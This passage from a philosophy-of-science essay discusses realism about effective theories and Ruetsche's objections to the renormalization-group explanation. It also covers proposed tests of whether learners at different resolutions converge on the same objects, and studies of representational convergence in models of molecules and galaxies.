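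Their argument covers universality, not every singular limit in Stakenborg's essay, but light can be treated similarly. Ladyman notes that ray optics holds approximately when the wavelength is small compared with the things the light meets, and that wave optics still holds when ray optics fails. For example, the edge of a shadow from a very small, distant lamp is perfectly sharp according to ray optics, but wave optics shows that it spreads into fringes a little under a millimetre wide when the wall is a metre behind the object. A learner that registers centimetres and one that registers tenths of a millimetre would describe the edge differently, but the finer one could calculate what the coarser one sees. The singular limit therefore makes the concept of a sharp edge inexact, but the concept can still be translated into the finer description.

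### Realism about effective theories

Scientific realists hold that successful theories are at least roughly right about what exists, including things nobody can see. Since many successful theories have turned out to be partly wrong, realists look for the parts that will last. The philosophers Porter Williams and James Fraser have proposed using the renormalization group to identify those parts. In particle physics, there are several ways to set the distance below which an effective theory no longer applies. Williams and Fraser suggest that realists should believe in the quantities that stay the same whichever way physicists set it.

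Ladyman and Lorenzetti discuss two objections to this kind of realism. Juha Saatsi argues that it commits us to believing in too many things. Newton's theory of gravity works very well within its range, so a realist about effective theories should believe in gravitational forces. But general relativity explains the same motions by the curvature of space and time, without any such force. Ladyman and Lorenzetti reply that the two theories describe the world at different scales, so the force can exist at one scale and be absent at another.

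The reply works if a scale includes not just size but also the smallest difference a learner can measure, as resolution does here. Both theories describe the orbit of Mercury, but their predictions for the slow turning of that orbit differ by 43 seconds of arc per century, or about a hundredth of a degree. A learner needs measurements precise enough to detect that difference to tell the theories apart in this case.

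Laura Ruetsche objects, in papers from 2018 and 2020, that effective realism may not be realism at all. Someone who believed only that the theory makes correct predictions within its range, and who talked about its particles for convenience, could agree with everything Williams and Fraser say. Ladyman and Lorenzetti accept that something is missing and draw on their own philosophy to supply it. They say a realist should also believe that the theory captures real structure in what is possible and necessary, so that it is right about what would have happened in other circumstances. This belief distinguishes the realist from the sceptic, but it does not follow from the renormalization group, so Ruetsche's objection to the original proposal stands.

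Ruetsche, in *A Problem of Scale* (2025), also questions part of the physics. The Standard Model consists of couplings that don't fade at low energies, and the usual explanation is that all the others have faded. A coupling *g* that fades has units. Fermi's, for example, comes in inverse GeV². To compare couplings with different units, physicists turn each into a pure number by multiplying it by a power of the highest energy Λ that the theory covers:

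g̃ = g × Λ^(d−4)

where *d* is 6 for Fermi's interaction and 4 for one whose coupling has no units. If a physicist lowers Λ a thousandfold, g̃ for Fermi's interaction becomes a million times smaller. To a first approximation *g* itself has not changed, so the whole effect comes from the factor of Λ. Ruetsche points out that one could use a fixed energy in that factor instead, and then g̃ would not fade at all. She asks whether a step that physicists take for convenience can carry the weight of the explanation.

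In predictions at a given energy E, the strength of Fermi's interaction is G_F × E², which falls as E falls, whatever units are used. Defining the coupling with a fixed energy instead of E moves the suppression from the coupling to the prediction but doesn't remove it. Another of Ruetsche's objections is harder to answer. The usual explanation leads us to expect low-energy theories to contain only couplings that don't fade, but Fermi's theory is built on one that does. This is a good reason not to treat a faded coupling as absent.

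Even if the realists win all these arguments, they will have shown mostly that couplings and fields are real. Someone convinced that the stiffness of steel is real still needs an argument that a particular steel table is one thing.

### Which cases support which reading

The gas, the cold magnet, the diffusing cloud and the chair fit natural abstraction best. In each, the summary that predicts well depends little on what the learner hoped to find.

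Scale-relative realism works better for things that keep their form while their parts change or can no longer be seen, such as the traffic jam. The critical magnet is another example, because learners at two resolutions agree about its law even though they count different numbers of domains.

The best support for observer-dependence comes from systems in which learners differ in what they register or in their purpose, often at the same resolution. Examples are the two learners of rule 150, the several exact coarse versions of rule 110, and the isolated pairs in the domino model, which one kind of program would discard and another would keep. None of these disagreements arises simply because one learner has a lower resolution than the other. Disagreements that do arise from lower resolution tend to involve small things, such as a jam of two cars, or a learner with too little memory to combine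 its observations.

### Tests on learners at other scales

The three readings make different predictions about learners whose data come from other scales. A direct test might train three learners on data from the same street, one using ordinary video, another using density and movement at a tenth of a millimetre, and the third using averages over ten metres and a minute. None would receive human labels or start from a network already trained on photographs.

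The learners would support natural abstraction if they developed variables for the same people and cars wherever their data carried enough information about them. To show this, a researcher would have to find a compact variable and show that changing it alters the learner's predictions for the whole body and little else. Working out someone's position from the learner's internal state would not be enough, since a complete list of atoms would also allow that. To show that a learner represents an agent boundary, the researcher would also have to show that it can predict what happens when the street lights go out and people can no longer see the kerb.

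Observer-dependence would gain support if learners studying the same street predicted equally well but divided it up in ways that no simple rule could connect. Scale-relative realism is harder to test because it allows different things to exist at different scales. The most damaging result would be for two kinds of measurement at the same scale to support incompatible sets of objects.

Two existing studies partly address this question. At the scale of atoms, *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take a molecule as a string of letters and others as a set of positions in space. The researchers gave the models the same structures and checked whether they represented the same ones as similar. Models with different kinds of input matched each other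 more closely than language models match vision models. The better a model predicted the energy of a material, the closer its internal representation was to that of the best model.

This counts against the idea that networks converge only when they learn from everyday photographs and text. But training data shaped the representations more than model design did, as Stakenborg would expect. When Edamadaka and colleagues tested the models on structures very unlike their training data, nearly all of them produced similar representations that contained little information. Learners can therefore agree because they have lost the same details.

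At the scale of galaxies, *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 existing models on pairs of observations of the same objects by different telescopes. The data came from *The Platonic Universe* (2025), an earlier test of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in astronomy. In all 139 comparisons, the similarities between objects in a model's representations of one set of observations matched those in its representations of the other better than chance. The match did not improve with model size.

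Duraphe and colleagues then tested whether the agreement helped with translation between surveys. They trained a simple formula to predict a galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light by the expansion of the universe, from a model's representation of one survey. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. The average score was 0.50 on the same survey, but when they applied the formula unchanged to the other survey, every score was negative, with a median of −1.43. In a separate test on other properties, the stage of the network where the surveys matched best gave worse predictions than the stage chosen for prediction in all eight comparisons.

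So two representations can place the same galaxies close together and still store redshift differently. The test was strict because it allowed no adjustment between surveys, and a translator given some matched examples might do better. Still, the result shows that similar representations are weak evidence for shared concepts.

A reader's comment on Stakenborg's essay describes smaller experiments in which a network that could memorise its texts learned nothing that carried over to new ones. When the same design had too much text to memorise, it formed groupings that did carry over. The commenter also reports that a similar method worked on gene activity, which would be hard to explain by shared human data alone. The comment gives too few details to be strong evidence, but it fits Wentworth and Lorell's suggestion that limited memory pushes learners towards natural latents.

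The studies of matter and galaxies don't test whether a model can find where one thing ends and another begins. The models of matter are given a molecule or crystal with its atoms already identified, and the astronomical models are given observations that astronomers have already matched to one catalogued source. A more direct test would give a model raw measurements of density or light and have it divide them into objects itself.
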